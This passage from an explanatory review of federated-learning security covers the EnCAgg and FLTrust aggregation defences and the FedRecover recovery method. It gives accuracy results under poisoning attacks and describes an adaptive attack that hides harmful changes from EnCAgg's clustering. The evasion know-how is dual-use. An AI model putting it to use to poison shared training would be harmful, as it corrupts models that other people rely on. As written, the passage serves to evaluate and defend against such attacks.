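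EnCAgg instead relies on the few clients that the server knows to be honest. It projects the updates onto two directions and groups those that lie close together. The distances between the trusted clients' updates determine the threshold for grouping. With four trusted clients there are six distances, and the default setting uses the second smallest. The server keeps the group that contains the trusted clients' updates and, for the moment, any isolated updates.

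Some isolated updates may come from honest clients with unusual data. A small neural network therefore generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. The server then groups the updates again, this time with the artificial points included, and an isolated update can join the honest group if an artificial point connects it. The server discards the artificial points and averages the real updates that remain.

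Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg with three untargeted attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a news-recommendation dataset. Malicious clients could behave honestly in some rounds to gain trust. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients. FLGuardian, another clustering defence, examines each layer of the network separately.

| Rule | No attack | *A Little Is Enough*, 10% | Min-Max, 10% | *A Little Is Enough*, 60% | Min-Max, 60% |
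|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 43.3% | 16.8% | 15.6% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.4% | 17.2% | 17.1% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 53.4% | 20.2% | 19.0% |
| FLGuardian | 81.4% | 80.4% | 80.1% | 16.6% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% |

The results for FLTrust fit the two-number example above, because both attacks disguise harmful updates as slightly unusual ones instead of reversing them. But these results come from the designers of a competing method. In the FLPoison benchmark, FLTrust had the best accuracy on CIFAR-10, and *A Little Is Enough* did little damage there.

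EnCAgg's results with 60% malicious clients are impressive, but Zhang and colleagues don't compare them with training only on clients known to be honest. With 12 of 20 clients malicious, the method allows the server to know up to four of the eight honest ones. A server that knows four could train on those alone. Without that model's accuracy, the benefit of the clustering is unclear.

Unlike Li and colleagues, they tested an attack designed to evade their own defence, EnCAgg. The attacker simulates the defence's grouping and keeps its update near the honest ones in the two directions that the server examines. It puts the harmful change in the remaining directions, where the grouping can't detect it. With 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 94.7% under EnCAgg and 73.1% under plain averaging. But with 10%, plain averaging still reached 95.5%, compared with 97.5% for EnCAgg, so the attack was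 a weak test of the defence at this more realistic share.

The paper's own mathematics suggests that a stronger attack may exist. For a malicious update that gets into the honest group, it limits the squared distance to an honest one to

γ²ε² + 2(n − 1)(d − 2)λ₂

Here ε is the grouping distance, γ a fixed setting, n the number of clients, d the number of parameters and λ₂ the variance along the second direction. With 20 clients and a million parameters, the last term is about 38 million times λ₂, so the malicious update could be about 6,200 times the standard deviation along that direction away. A real attack may not reach this worst case, but the bound offers little reassurance for large models. The experiments also leave out backdoors, and an attacker can make the model mislabel a single sandal with a far smaller deviation than is needed to reduce its accuracy in general.

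### Removing an attacker's influence

Expelling a malicious client stops future attacks but leaves its earlier contributions in the model. The simplest remedy is to retrain from the beginning without that client. FedRecover tries to make this cheaper by storing every update and global model from the original training. During recovery, it asks the honest clients for real updates in the first few rounds and estimates most of the later ones:

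estimated update = stored update + H · (recovered model − stored model)

Suppose a client's stored gradient was 0.2 when a parameter was 3.0, and that parameter is 2.5 in the recovered model. If the curvature H is 0.4, the server estimates the client's new gradient as 0.2 + 0.4 × (2.5 − 3.0) = 0. The server requests real updates at regular intervals, when an estimate looks abnormal, and in the final rounds.

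When Khan and colleagues repeated the FedRecover method on MNIST, it raised accuracy to 91% after an attack had reduced it from 92% to 80%. On harder datasets, the recovered models fell short of the original accuracy by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 on CIFAR-10. FedRecover lost some accuracy on these two datasets even when nobody had attacked the original training, so part of the shortfall comes from its estimates.

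Retraining from scratch was sometimes a better choice than FedRecover. In one comparison, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy using 40 rounds' worth of real updates, while retraining for 40 rounds with only the honest clients reached about 80%. Retraining also needs no stored updates, which took up about 200 gigabytes for a long FedSGD run on MNIST.

Both methods depend on knowing which clients to exclude. FedRecover relies on a detector such as FLDetector, so an attack that defeats the detector also undermines the recovery. Malicious clients that escape detection can poison the second training run, and that run also loses the data of honest clients that the detector wrongly flags. Secure aggregation is also a problem for FedRecover, because the server never receives the individual updates it would have to store.

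Phones are harder still, because a phone that joined one round in a thousand has left almost no history for estimating its later updates, and it may be unavailable when the organiser wants to retrain.
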